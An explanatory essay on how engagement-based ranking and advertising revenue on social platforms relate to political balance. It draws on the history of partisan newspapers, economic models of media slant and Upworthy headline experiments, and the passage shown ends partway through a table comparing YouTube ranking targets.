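# Advertising, engagement ranking and political balance on online platforms

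## How an ad-funded feed earns money, and what balance means

Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X are free for most users and earn most of their money by selling advertising. Users mainly see a feed, a scrolling list of posts with ads in between. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, and Twitter (now X) and Instagram worked roughly that way until 2016. Most large platforms now use engagement-based ranking instead. Their software predicts which posts each user is most likely to engage with and puts those at the top. Engagement means measurable actions such as clicking, liking, replying, sharing or spending time on a post.

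Many people suspect that this arrangement gives companies little reason to show balanced political content. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) summarises a more general concern, raised by economists and competition authorities, that ad funding may weaken platforms' incentives to invest in quality. The political version adds that provocative posts hold attention, which brings in ad money, so fair-minded posts lose out to angry ones. That could be right, but it depends on how a post leads to a payment and on which of at least three meanings of "balanced" is intended.

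### From a post to a payment

X has described its own ranking in some detail. According to the notes that X (2026) published with its code, the software behind the "For You" feed starts by collecting candidate posts: recent ones from accounts the user follows, and others that a similarity search picks out from the rest of the network. Filters drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked accounts. A neural network then looks at the user's past likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each remaining post, the probability of fifteen different actions. They include liking, replying, reposting and lingering on the post, and also blocking its author or reporting it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

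score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The system makes a few adjustments, such as lowering the scores of repeated posts by one author, then puts the highest-scoring posts into the feed. A separate module places the ads and checks for brand safety, the industry's term for advertisers' efforts to keep their ads away from content that could harm their reputation.

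Nothing in that sum refers to politics or fairness. Real systems are more complicated than the formula. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, describes a weighted sum of engagement predictions as the typical core, often with hundreds of other terms added. Some of those terms score a post's quality.

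A feed's ranking depends heavily on how much weight it gives each kind of engagement. X's notes leave out these weights, but Twitter published some in 2023. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics pointed out in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* that a reply counted for many times as much as a like. Facebook has also ranked by a weighted mix of likes, reactions, comments and reshares since 2018.

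In this invented example, a like has a weight of 1, and a comment or a share has a weight of 10. Two posts about the same tax bill are candidates for the top of a user's feed. One is a balanced explainer, and the model predicts a 4 percent chance of a like, 0.5 percent of a comment and 0.5 percent of a share. The other is a provocative post accusing one party of theft, and the model predicts a 2 percent chance of a like, 3 percent of a comment and 1 percent of a share.

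- Explainer: 1 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.005 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.14
- Provocative post: 1 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.03 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.42

The provocative post scores three times as high as the explainer, even though people are twice as likely to like the explainer. If only likes counted, the explainer would win. If the model also predicted a 0.5 percent chance that the user would block the account behind the provocative post, and blocks had a weight of −60, that post's score would drop to 0.12 and it would finish second. The kind of post that engagement ranking favours therefore depends on which actions the engineers count and how heavily they weight them.

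None of this has earned anyone a cent yet. The money comes from ad impressions, each of which is one display of one ad to one user. Advertisers usually quote the price per thousand impressions, or CPM. As an identity:

revenue = users × time per user × ads per minute × price per ad

Ads per minute depend on how fast people scroll and on the ad load, the share of items in the feed that are ads. Someone who scrolls past eight items a minute, one in ten of them an ad, sees 0.8 ads a minute. Continuing the invented example, suppose the CPM is $7 and a session lasts 20 minutes. The user sees 16 ads and the company earns 11.2 cents. If posts like the provocative one lengthen the session by one minute, the company earns another 0.8 × $0.007 = $0.0056, or $560,000 over 100 million sessions.

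The extra minute is a separate assumption that doesn't follow from the scores. A score of 0.42 is a prediction about likes, comments and shares, and a user may well post an angry reply and then close the app. The ad price is also an assumption. If advertisers disliked the angrier feed enough to push the CPM below about $6.67, the 21-minute session would earn less than the 20-minute one.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, provides a real example of the identity. Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or 97.6 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). For the quarter before, Meta (2026) reported 3 percent more daily users than a year earlier, 14 percent more ad impressions and a 12 percent higher average price per ad. The last two increases, multiplied together, come close to the 27 percent growth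 in ad revenue. The average user saw roughly 11 percent more ads, whether through longer use or a denser feed. Ad revenue was about 18 cents per daily user per day, so the invented 11-cent session is plausible.

A company can't raise each factor independently. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, build this constraint into a model of an ad-funded platform. The platform earns a fixed amount for each unit of attention that goes to ads. A viewer gets *vq − c* from a unit of attention spent on content in a category she cares about, where *q* is the content's quality, *v* is how much she values quality and *c* is the cost of her attention. From an ad she gets only *−c*. She tolerates ads to get the content, and she stops scrolling if the platform shows too many. The platform therefore has to allocate some attention to content, both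 to keep viewers and to reward the people who make it. Quality as the viewer judges it has commercial value in this model, but a viewer may rate a one-sided rant very highly.

### Why companies rank by engagement

The simplest reason platforms rank posts by engagement is that it is easy to measure. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that a company may care about ad revenue, returning users and perhaps even civic goals, but nobody has a good way to trace any of these to showing one post to one user at one moment. Engagement gives feedback on every post in the feed, so companies use it as a proxy for those goals, though their engineers know it is imperfect. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that employers also often tie staff performance metrics and incentives to engagement, which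 reinforces its use.

Ranked feeds also keep people around. Cunningham and colleagues collected the public results of experiments in which a platform gave some users a chronological or nearly chronological feed:

| Experiment | Change compared with the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 3% less time after 10 days, and still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | 20% less time on average over three months |
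| Instagram, 2020 | 10% less time on average over three months |
| Twitter, long-running group begun in 2016 | about 38% fewer posts seen per day |

An experiment on 8 million social media users in India went further and replaced the ranking with random posts. Usage fell by 35 percent, according to *News Consumption in the Digital Age*, a review of research on online news (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026). These effects are large, but removing Instagram's whole ranking reduced usage by 10 percent, so the extra minute in the invented example, 5 percent of a session, seems high for a single type of post.

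Cunningham and colleagues identify several limits to these comparisons. The ranked feed in each test was the full production version, with its quality terms and other adjustments, so the results don't isolate the effect of engagement prediction. The "chronological" feeds usually had some filters too. The tests also measured only effects on the people reading the feed. If ranking changes what politicians and publishers post, everyone in both groups sees the consequences, so comparing the groups doesn't capture that effect.

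In his essay *Ranking by Engagement*, Tom Cunningham, that paper's lead author, argues that company leaders care most about long-run retention, meaning whether users keep coming back, and would generally give up a good deal of engagement for a small gain in it. He separates two kinds of content that critics tend to lump together. Low-quality content, such as clickbait, spam and misleading headlines, gets clicks but leaves people with a poor experience, so a company can raise retention by showing less of it. "Sensitive" content, in which he includes nudity, hate speech and partisan speech, also gets clicks, but it typically brings people back.

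In an experiment, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed ranking with fewer quality terms. Removing the terms aimed at clickbait and "adsfarm" sites had the biggest effect. After a month, these users were slightly more active, with about 0.4 percent more impressions, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A company that tracks retention for long enough therefore has a commercial reason to fight clickbait.

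If the second half is right, a platform has no such reason to hold back partisan posts. Cunningham adds that when platforms asked users directly what they wanted to see, the answers about sensitive content were often fairly positive, to the companies' disappointment. The pressure against such content comes instead from advertisers, journalists, app stores, regulators and the company's own staff. But companies also get into trouble when people catch them making judgements about political content, so according to Cunningham they prefer to act on it indirectly, through other signals that correlate with it.

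Writers disagree about how much of this is about money. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because they can sell that attention, which makes the feeds "good for advertisers first and users second". In Lawfare, a group of writers with two decades of experience working in and studying large platforms rejected that picture of companies' motives. Cunningham's account partly supports both views. Leaders do sacrifice engagement, but they do it to retain users, and users who keep coming back see more ads.

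### Three meanings of balance

Someone who complains that a feed is unbalanced may mean any of these:

- **Balanced exposure**: the user's feed contains content from more than one political side.
- **Balanced item**: a single article or post treats opposing positions fairly.
- **Even amplification**: the ranking raises or lowers the reach of each political side by about the same amount.

A ranking can easily meet one of these standards, even amplification or balanced exposure, without meeting the other. Suppose a user follows nine left-leaning accounts for every right-leaning one, all equally active, so that a chronological feed would be 90 percent left and 10 percent right. A ranking that doubles the number of posts the user sees from each side amplifies both equally, but the split stays at 90 to 10. If the ranking instead produces an equal split in a feed of the same total length, exposure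 is balanced, but the right's reach has grown fivefold and the left's has fallen by almost half. A campaign manager on the left would cite those figures as evidence of bias.

Neither feed has to contain any balanced items. A user who sees an equal number of insults from each party has balanced exposure but nothing fair to read. Conversely, a reader who gets all her news from one left-leaning newspaper may see scrupulous reporting every day but never hear from anyone on the right.

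Researchers who label each post by its source can miss differences in slant between articles from the same outlet. Capozza and colleagues cite an analysis of the hard news that the 100 most-visited US outlets published online in 2019. Differences between outlets accounted for only about 33 percent of the variation in political slant, and differences between articles from the same outlet accounted for the rest. A feed with links to both a liberal and a conservative paper could still be one-sided, depending on which articles the ranking selected.

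Low hostility is a fourth property, and many studies measure it instead of the other three. They usually look for toxic content, meaning rude, disrespectful or hostile text, which is easier to measure because a classifier can score a post without knowing who is reading it. To measure exposure, a researcher needs to see a person's whole feed. Measuring amplification also requires a second feed showing what that person would have seen without the ranking. But a toxicity score can't establish whether a post is balanced, since a polite post can be one-sided and a fair summary of a bitter argument may quote hostile language.

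A ranking change can lower a feed's toxicity score while making users' exposure to political views less balanced. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues examined what would happen if Twitter ranked posts by what users say they want to see. Angry, partisan and hostile posts became less common, but the change might also have reinforced echo chambers, because people may prefer pleasant posts from their own side.

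### The hypothesis in four steps

The argument that ad-funded platforms have weak incentives for balance has four steps, each of which could be false.

1. **Provocative political posts get more engagement than balanced ones.** The comparison has to be with balanced posts, which is less common in the research than one might expect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a well-known 2021 study in which posts about the opposing political group got about twice as many shares as posts about the author's own group. That is striking, but neither kind of post need be balanced.

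2. **That engagement raises revenue.** Users have to stay longer or return more often, and the price of ads must not fall by enough to cancel the gain. The sums may also be small. During the 2024 US election, the median participant in one smartphone study that Capozza and colleagues describe saw election-related terms for only 21 seconds a day.

3. **Ranking therefore gives provocative posts more reach than a chronological feed would.** The awkward word is "therefore". Ranking could promote such posts even if they earned the company nothing extra, simply because engineers use engagement as a convenient proxy. In that case a platform that lived on subscriptions and kept the same formula would have the same problem. Companies can also break the link on purpose. In 2021 Facebook stopped raising political posts for their predicted comments and shares, according to a Wall Street Journal report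 that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and two other platforms told their workshop that they used modified ranking for civic and health content.

4. **Balance loses reach as a result.** This needs a test in each of the three senses separately. Provocative posts from left and right might rise together, which would leave amplification even while fair-minded articles sank. They might also take their extra space from cooking videos and holiday photos, and then balanced reporting would lose nothing at all.

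## Why advertising was once expected to favour moderate news

Historians of the American press have often credited advertising with freeing newspapers from political parties, which is the reverse of the newer view that advertising encourages one-sided political content. Newspapers that depended on party money had to please the party. Selling advertising instead gave publishers a reason to attract as many readers as possible. Since advertisers' customers included both Republicans and Democrats, publishers had a commercial reason to avoid offending either side.

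The historical evidence for this is decent, although many other things changed at the same time as advertising. The argument also relies on everyone who buys a paper getting the same content, which was true in print but is not true online.

### From party papers to independent ones

For most of the nineteenth century, American newspapers were openly partisan. According to economist Maria Petrova's *Newspapers and Parties* (2009), parties steered government printing contracts to friendly papers, let those papers' reporters into party meetings and told members they had a duty to subscribe. Brooklyn's rules allowed up to $100,000 (roughly $1.5 million in 2000 dollars) for four official party papers to publish new local laws. In return, the papers had to support the party's official decisions.

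Fifty years later, most big-city dailies at least claimed to be independent. Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2006), in *The Rise of the Fourth Estate*, collected the stated affiliations of daily papers in 152 large US cities:

| | 1870 | 1900 | 1920 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of dailies calling themselves independent | 11% | 34% | 62% |
| Independent papers' share of circulation | 26% | 42% | 73% |
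| Daily copies per resident | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

The count is generous because it includes papers that called themselves "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democratic". Without them, the 1920 share of dailies drops to 40 percent. James Hamilton, whose book *All the News That's Fit to Sell* covers the same period, found a similar starting point, with 87 percent of big-city dailies allied with one of the two main parties in 1870, according to Nieman Lab. By 1880, the New York Sun, a mass-market paper that originally sold for a penny, was telling advertisers that its only guide was common sense.

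A newspaper could call itself independent without changing its coverage, so Gentzkow and colleagues also looked at what papers printed. In a database of mostly small-town newspapers, the word "slander" appeared about a twelfth as often as the neutral word "January" in the 1850s, but only a thirtieth as often by the 1920s. They then compared coverage of two scandals that hurt Republican administrations: Crédit Mobilier, a railroad bribery affair of the early 1870s, and Teapot Dome, a 1920s affair over oil leases. In 1872 the Republican Albany Evening Journal told its readers that knaves had invented the bribery story and fools were spreading it. Such abuse had almost vanished from the Teapot Dome coverage, but Republican papers were not much fairer, because they still left out damaging stories that they could have printed. By then, though, most city residents could get those stories from an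 independent paper.

### How much of this was advertising?

Gentzkow and colleagues explain the change with a small model. A publisher has a story that embarrasses the paper's own side. Printing it attracts *C* extra readers, each worth *a − c*, where *a* is the advertising revenue per reader and *c* is the cost of printing a copy. Suppressing it earns political favours or spares the owner some discomfort. The publisher prints the story if *C*(*a − c*) is larger than the value of suppressing it.

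Suppose the story would bring in 5,000 extra readers, each worth one cent. Printing it earns $50, so the newspaper will turn down party favours worth $40 to suppress it. In a smaller town with only 2,000 extra readers, printing it earns $20, so the newspaper will accept the favours and drop the story. Growing cities, cheaper paper and richer advertisers all increase the profit a newspaper loses by suppressing a story. The argument depends on readers wanting informative news and on the value of political favours growing more slowly than the market, though a party might well pay more to influence a newspaper with more readers.

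Advertising grew from about 50 percent of newspaper income in 1880 to 64 percent in 1910. But the real price of newsprint also fell by about four-fifths between 1870 and 1910, cities expanded and competition increased. Gentzkow and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these changes. They estimate that population growth alone could account for about a third of the rise in independent papers' share of circulation.

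Petrova tried to isolate the effect of advertising, using an advertising agency's directory that listed the rates and political affiliations of 7,319 newspapers from 1880 to 1885. She compared papers within the same county as local advertising rates changed, adjusting the rates for circulation. A one-standard-deviation rise in local rates made a paper 2.4 percentage points more likely to be independent. She calculates that rising rates explain about 32 percent of the increase in independent papers over those years.

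Independent papers may have been able to charge advertisers more. To address this, Petrova used city rules in Massachusetts that restricted billboards and the distribution of handbills and newspapers. Billboards competed with newspaper advertising, so limits on them should have raised newspaper rates for reasons that had little to do with politics. Many of the rules followed a public outcry over a patent medicine advertisement painted on a rock near Niagara Falls. This method gave effects of 44 to 73 percentage points for the same one-standard-deviation rise, far larger than the earlier 2.4. Petrova suspects that measurement error explains why these estimates exceed the ordinary ones for the same cities. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. In the published version, Petrova (2011) also used the timing of large changes in advertising rates to study when new papers entered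 the market.

Some of her other findings don't fit the mass-audience explanation well. About 90 percent of the papers in her sample were weeklies, and the independent weeklies had smaller circulations than the partisan ones, so they can't have been independent in order to reach the largest audience. Advertising may instead have let editors do without party money and print what they liked, or new papers may have been filling a gap in the market. Existing papers also switched in both directions, with 280 going from partisan to independent and 259 from independent to partisan.

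Politics also affected whether papers were independent. County seats were richer and had higher advertising rates than other towns in the same county, but they had fewer independent papers, probably because they had more printing contracts to hand out. New papers were also more likely to be partisan if they started in a presidential election year. "Independent" in this research means free of party control, and Petrova notes that independent papers weren't necessarily less biased.

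### Why two rival papers might meet in the middle

The clearest theoretical case for moderation comes from Jaskold Gabszewicz, Laussel and Sonnac (2001), in *Press advertising and the ascent of the \`Pensée Unique'*. Their model has two newspapers and makes the following assumptions, which Antonielli and Filistrucchi (2012), in *Collusion and the Political Differentiation of Newspapers*, lay out in detail:

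- Readers are spread evenly along a line from 0 (far left) to 1 (far right), and everyone buys exactly one paper.
- A reader pays the cover price and also bears a cost of *t* × (distance)², where the distance is between her views and the paper's. A large *t* means that readers care a lot about politics.
- Readers neither like nor dislike the ads.
- Advertisers care only about how many readers a paper has, and can buy space in both papers. Each paper therefore earns a fixed amount *k* per reader from advertising.
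- Publishers choose their political positions first, then their cover prices and then their advertising rates. A cover price can't go below zero.

Without advertising, the two papers choose opposite ends of the line. A publisher who moves towards the centre gains some of the rival's readers, but the papers are then more alike, so readers switch more easily for a lower price. Both publishers cut their prices, and the one who moved loses more money from this than the extra readers bring in. At opposite ends, each paper charges *c + t*, where *c* is the cost of printing a copy.

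A little advertising doesn't change the publishers' political positions. Each reader now brings in *k* from advertisers, so the publishers compete harder for readers and cut their cover prices by exactly *k*. Readers get all the benefit, and profits don't change. But once advertising revenue is large enough, moving to the centre pushes the cover price down to zero, and it can't fall any further. A publisher can then try to win its rival's readers without causing more price cuts, and each new reader still brings in a profit of *k − c*.

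An invented market with 100 readers, a printing cost of 50 cents and *t* equal to $1 shows the switch:

| Ad revenue per reader | Positions | Cover price | Profit per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Far left and far right | $1.50 | $50 |
| $0.60 | Far left and far right | $0.90 | $50 |
| $1.20 | Both at the centre | 0 | $35 |

In the last row, both papers would be better off at the extremes, charging 30 cents and earning $50 each. But the left-wing publisher could move to 0.9, beside its right-wing rival at 1. Both papers would become free, and 95 of the 100 readers would be closer to the left-wing publisher's paper, bringing in $66.50 at 70 cents each. The rival would then want to move as well. The only stable arrangement is for both to be in the middle, where neither gains by moving. With advertising revenue of 60 cents, the same move from the extremes would earn only about $10, so neither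 publisher would make it.

The extremes stop being stable once *k − c* exceeds half of *t*, though either outcome is possible between about 0.35*t* and 0.5*t*. So the model doesn't predict that advertising always moderates the news. If readers care enough about politics, papers stay at the extremes unless advertising is extremely lucrative, which is a fairly serious limitation for a theory of political news.

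Jaskold Gabszewicz and his co-authors described the central outcome in critical terms. They used *pensée unique*, a disparaging French term for a single accepted way of thinking, and wrote of editors selling "tasteless political messages" to build a bigger audience for advertisers. If two centrist newspapers are identical, a reader cannot get balanced exposure by buying both. A centrist newspaper sits between the left and the right, but it may not treat them fairly.

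The newspaper result also depends on how audiences respond to ads. Antonielli and Filistrucchi cite studies that found no effect of advertising on sales of daily papers in Italy, the US and Belgium, but they also cite evidence that television viewers dislike it. If ads are annoying, free outlets can still compete by showing fewer of them, which may again give rivals a reason to keep their content different. Some models with ad-averse viewers still produce similar programmes, but ad aversion makes the newspaper result harder to apply to a free feed full of ads.

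US newspapers earned $49 billion from advertising and $11 billion from circulation in 2005, according to Pew Research Center figures cited by Capozza and colleagues. By 2022 advertising revenue had fallen by 80 percent, while circulation revenue had barely changed. If the model is right, this loss gives papers more reason to move apart politically.

### Advertisers want more than a headcount

Real advertisers also care about what a paper prints, especially about them. IPdigIT's *When sheiks and cheques shake the media* (2014) describes how costly it can be for a magazine to publish news that upsets a major advertiser, and discusses research on whether car makers' advertising affects reviews in a leading German car magazine. A publisher free of party control might still worry about upsetting its advertisers.

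In a model by Matthew Ellman and Fabrizio Germano, which Petrova cites, more advertising can either increase or reduce newspapers' bias towards advertisers. The effect depends on how strongly newspapers compete and whether advertisers can credibly threaten to withdraw their ads. This bias, such as burying a story about a faulty car, is different from favouring a political party, though the two overlap when car safety becomes a political issue. Today's brand safety rules create another kind of pressure.

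Capozza and colleagues cite work by David Strömberg in which groups that advertisers value more get more news coverage. A newspaper might therefore avoid offending either party and still give little coverage to poor people.

### When readers prefer to be agreed with

All this assumes that publishers lose readers by taking sides. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) instead assumes that people enjoy news that confirms what they already believe. Newspapers can provide such news without lying, by choosing which facts to mention. When unemployment rises from 6.1 to 6.3 percent, one paper can run the headline "Recession Fears Grow" above a photo of a queue for benefits, and another can run "Turnaround in Sight" with a quote from an optimistic stock market strategist.

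In their model, a paper receives some data *d*, adds a slant *s* and reports *n = d + s*. A reader with belief *b* who pays a price *P* gets

utility = *ū* − *χs*² − *φ*(*n − b*)² − *P*

where *ū* is the basic value of reading the news, *χ* is how much she dislikes slant and *φ* is how much she dislikes being contradicted. Her favourite slant is the one that makes the two penalties together as small as possible:

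*s* = *φ*(*b − d*) / (*χ + φ*)

A reader may believe that a figure rose by 1.0 points when the data show a rise of 0.2. If she dislikes departures from the data as much as departures from her belief, she is happiest with a story that suggests a rise of 0.6, halfway between the two.

If readers want only information (*φ* = 0), newspapers report the data without slant, whether or not they have competitors. If all readers share a belief, competing newspapers all slant towards it, and competition only lowers their prices. If readers disagree, as they do about politics, two newspapers divide the market and slant towards the extremes. A conscientious reader of both could still piece together an accurate picture, but few people read both.

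The newspapers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model earn their money from readers and carry no advertising. Their result therefore resembles the first row in the table above, where two newspapers without advertising move apart politically to avoid a price war. The two theories don't really contradict each other, and both leave open what an ad-funded outlet does when its readers want their views confirmed.

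Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) that slant can arise even if readers want only the truth. In their model, readers can't easily tell a good newspaper from a bad one, so they judge a paper partly by whether its reports seem plausible. Suppose a reader is 80 percent sure that a policy failed. She thinks her paper is equally likely to be always right or no better than a coin toss. If it reports failure, her confidence in the paper rises from 50 to about 62 percent. If it reports success, her confidence drops to about 29 percent. A publisher who cares about reputation will therefore be tempted to report failure whatever the evidence. The temptation is weaker when readers soon find out what happened, as they do with weather forecasts and election results. Competition can also weaken it, because a rival may expose the error.

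Gentzkow and Shapiro later measured slant directly in *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010). They counted how often US daily papers used phrases typical of Republicans in Congress, such as "death tax", or of Democrats, such as "estate tax". This method assumes that the language of Congress is a good guide to slant in the news, which is reasonable, but it misses, for example, which stories a paper ignores. Papers in more Republican areas used more Republican phrases. Readers' politics accounted for roughly 20 percent of the variation in slant, while ownership, as The Economist put it, "explained virtually none". Many of these papers had little local competition and relied mainly on advertising, but they seem to have aimed for the political middle of their own city, which could be far from the national middle.

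### One edition or many

An invented example shows why the older view could hold for newspapers but not for feeds. A publisher has 100 potential readers: 30 on the left, 40 in the centre and 30 on the right. Advertisers pay for reading time. Each reader would spend 6 minutes on a balanced edition. A left-wing edition would get 10 minutes from each reader on the left, 4 from each in the centre and none from those on the right. For a right-wing edition, the left and right figures are swapped.

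| What the publisher offers | Left | Centre | Right | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One balanced edition | 180 | 240 | 180 | 600 |
| One left-wing edition | 300 | 160 | 0 | 460 |
| A personalised edition for each group | 300 | 240 | 300 | 840 |

If a publisher can offer only one edition, a balanced one does much better than a left-leaning one, which would gain too little on the left to make up for losing the right and boring the centre. But if each group can get its own edition, staying balanced loses 240 minutes of readers' time. Readers' tastes are the same in both cases, and the money comes from advertising in both.

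Competition can have the same effect without any personalisation. Suppose three publishers produce balanced papers and each gets 200 of the 600 minutes. If one of them moves to the left, it gets all 30 left-wing readers for 10 minutes each, or 300 minutes. Another can do the same on the right, and the third keeps the centre and its 240 minutes. This may partly explain why ad-funded outlets often stayed partisan. In 1920, 38 percent of big-city dailies still declared a party affiliation. Owners' convictions were another reason. Gentzkow and colleagues mention Colonel McCormick of the Chicago Tribune, who had strong right-wing views and made sure his paper supported them.

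In print, extra editions were expensive. The two partisan editions in the example add 120 minutes each, so a publisher would produce them only if each cost less than those minutes were worth. Print publishers also knew little about individual readers. Capozza and colleagues explain that publishers could see circulation and the general make-up of their audience, but not which articles kept people buying the paper. Online, a publisher can see what each reader opens, then change which stories appear, how the headlines frame them and, with generative AI, even the text. A social media platform can assemble a different feed for each user from existing posts. Economists disagree about when one-sided feeds are more profitable.

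The example also depends heavily on the assumption that people on the left and right spend 10 minutes with an edition that takes their side. If they spent only 6, personalisation would produce 600 minutes, the same as the balanced edition.

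## Clickbait and the ranking of content by clicks

A newspaper sold all its stories in one bundle, so the publisher could print a dull but important report on the budget beside the football results without losing many readers. On the web, people increasingly reached single articles through search engines and social media, and publishers earned advertising money each time someone opened a page. Each story now had to attract its own readers, and most people saw only its headline.

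Suppose a site earns $10 from ads for every thousand page views, and 10 million people see a link to one of its stories. The story earns $580 if 0.58 percent of them click, and $940 if a different headline raises that to 0.94 percent. The second headline may take five minutes to write, while a better story could take weeks.

That incentive contributed to a boom in clickbait, headlines and posts designed to attract clicks by provoking curiosity or emotion that the content often doesn't justify. The boom lasted roughly from 2006, when Facebook launched its News Feed, to 2017. By then Facebook and YouTube had both changed their rankings to counter clickbait.

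### How Upworthy tested its headlines

The best-known clickbait publisher was Upworthy, an American site that started in 2012 and promoted stories about social issues. At its peak it reached up to 85 million people a month (NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, *Who’s Attracted to a Clickbait Headline?*). *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) describes an early success that came from recaptioning an existing video. The founders replaced "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" with "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", and the video got 17 million views.

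The new caption uses a curiosity gap, which means it gives readers enough information to raise a question but leaves out the answer. The idea comes from psychologists who argue that people become curious when they notice they are missing a particular piece of information. Curiosity seems to peak when people know something but not everything. In one lab experiment, participants were most curious about the answer to a trivia question when they were about 50 percent confident they already knew it.

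Upworthy didn't rely on its writers' instincts to find the right gap. It ran an A/B test, which shows randomly chosen groups of people different versions of the same thing and compares what they do. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021), in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, describe the procedure:

1. Writers made several "packages" for one article, each with a headline and an image.
2. When someone opened any page on the site, the software picked one of the packages at random and displayed it there as a link.
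3. The software counted how many people received each package and how many clicked on it.
4. Editors watched the counts on a dashboard, stopped the test when they had seen enough, and chose a package to publish across the site. They usually picked the one with the most clicks per view, but they could overrule the numbers.

The archive contains 32,487 of these tests from January 2013 to April 2015, with 538 million impressions and 8.2 million clicks. The click rates of 0.58 and 0.94 percent in the example above come from a real test, which *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) reproduces. Upworthy tried four headlines on a story about marijuana, and the best one got 62 percent more clicks than the worst.

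One test proves little, though. The average package in the archive had about 3,600 impressions, so the two rates would mean about 34 clicks against 21. Chance could easily produce that gap between the best and worst of four equally good headlines. The dashboard's "significance" figure was no help, since it was a home-made calculation that engineers kept changing. Upworthy's editors must sometimes have picked headlines that won by luck. Researchers have an advantage because they can combine thousands of tests.

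### What made people click

Robertson and colleagues tested how emotional language in headlines affects clicks. They kept 12,448 tests in which at least two different headlines competed, covering 53,699 headlines and 205 million impressions, and used a standard dictionary to count positive and negative words. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent. They had registered the prediction in advance, and it also held with two other dictionaries.

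The effect is small. From the average click rate of 1.39 percent, one more negative word adds about three clicks per 10,000 impressions. Upworthy marketed itself as a positive outlet, so its readers may have been less drawn to negative headlines than most people. The study also does not fully establish that negative words caused the extra clicks. Upworthy randomised which readers saw which headline, but writers chose the words, and a headline containing "awful" may also have been funnier or more specific than the alternatives. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and complexity, which removes only some of these differences.

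Headlines about "Government & Economy" got fewer clicks than those on other topics, but negative words increased their clicks more than they did for any other topic. An editor who needs clicks on a story about a tax bill therefore has an unusually strong reason to make the headline negative. The topic labels are rough. A computer generated them, and people who checked a sample matched headlines to their assigned topics only 51 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

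The results for particular emotions fit less well with the idea that outrage attracts clicks. Words associated with sadness raised click rates, while moral language and words associated with fear lowered them. Anger had no clear effect, although an exploratory analysis linked some blended emotions, including outrage, to more clicks. Robertson and colleagues suggest that anger may matter more for sharing, because people share in public, where they want to signal which group they belong to, whereas they click in private. If so, a ranking that rewards shares could favour different political posts from one that rewards clicks.

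Language about groups is more closely related to partisan conflict than sad words are. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) analysed 43,932 Upworthy headlines in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* and found that the effect of group language on clicks added to that of negativity. Another analysis of the Upworthy archive, summarised by Matias (2024), compared 24,333 pairs of headlines and found that words such as "they" raised the click rate and words such as "we" lowered it.

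A count of negative words, like a toxicity score, can't show whether a headline is balanced. The tests suggest that a fair headline would often get a few more clicks if its writer made it gloomier or mentioned a rival group. They don't show whether a balanced story would get more clicks than a partisan one, because every headline in a test led to the same story.

Publishers also knew less about clickbait than they thought. Banerjee and Urminsky (2025), in *The Language That Drives Engagement*, took a wide range of headline features from earlier research and industry advice, checked with human readers that their software measured them properly, and tested their effects on clicks in thousands of Upworthy experiments. The features did affect clicks overall, but the advice did not reliably predict whether a feature would increase or reduce clicks.

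Aubin Le Quéré and Matias collected nine earlier results on the curiosity gap. In two, curiosity headlines did better than plain summaries, in three they did worse, and in four there was no clear difference. To explain the conflict, they scored Upworthy headlines for concreteness. Words that name something people can perceive score high ("tomato" gets 5 out of 5), and abstract words score low ("idea" gets 1.62). They then compared headlines within each of 8,977 tests.

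In tests where all the headlines were very vague, the more concrete ones got more clicks, with a predicted click rate of 0.91 percent against 0.86. In tests where all the headlines were very concrete, the vaguer ones got more, with 1.17 percent against 1.06. Upworthy's writers gave too much detail more often than too little. A vaguer headline would have won more clicks in about half the tests, while more detail would have helped in only 9 percent. This may be because Upworthy attracted readers who liked teasing headlines.

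In 2023 a researcher noticed that some packages in the archive had received suspiciously unequal numbers of viewers. Matias and his co-authors traced the problem to tests run between June 2013 and January 2014, about 22 percent of the total. Their best guess is that a cache, which stores copies of web pages to handle heavy traffic, served one package to everyone for a while and then switched to the next, so morning readers might have seen one headline and afternoon readers another. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results.

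### Better targets, and what they missed

YouTube had the same problem when it ranked videos by views. Uploaders could rank higher by using a misleading title or thumbnail, since a view counted even if the viewer left after ten seconds. In 2012 YouTube began to rank by watch time instead. Views promptly fell by about 20 percent, as YouTube executive Cristos Goodrow recalled in 2021. Later the company also asked samples of viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counted time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watch time", and trained a model to predict how other viewers would answer.

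With invented figures for three videos about an election, each recommended to 100 people, the three targets give different winners:

| Video | Clicks | Minutes per click | Total minutes | Minutes from viewers who give 4 or 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Balanced explainer | 5 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
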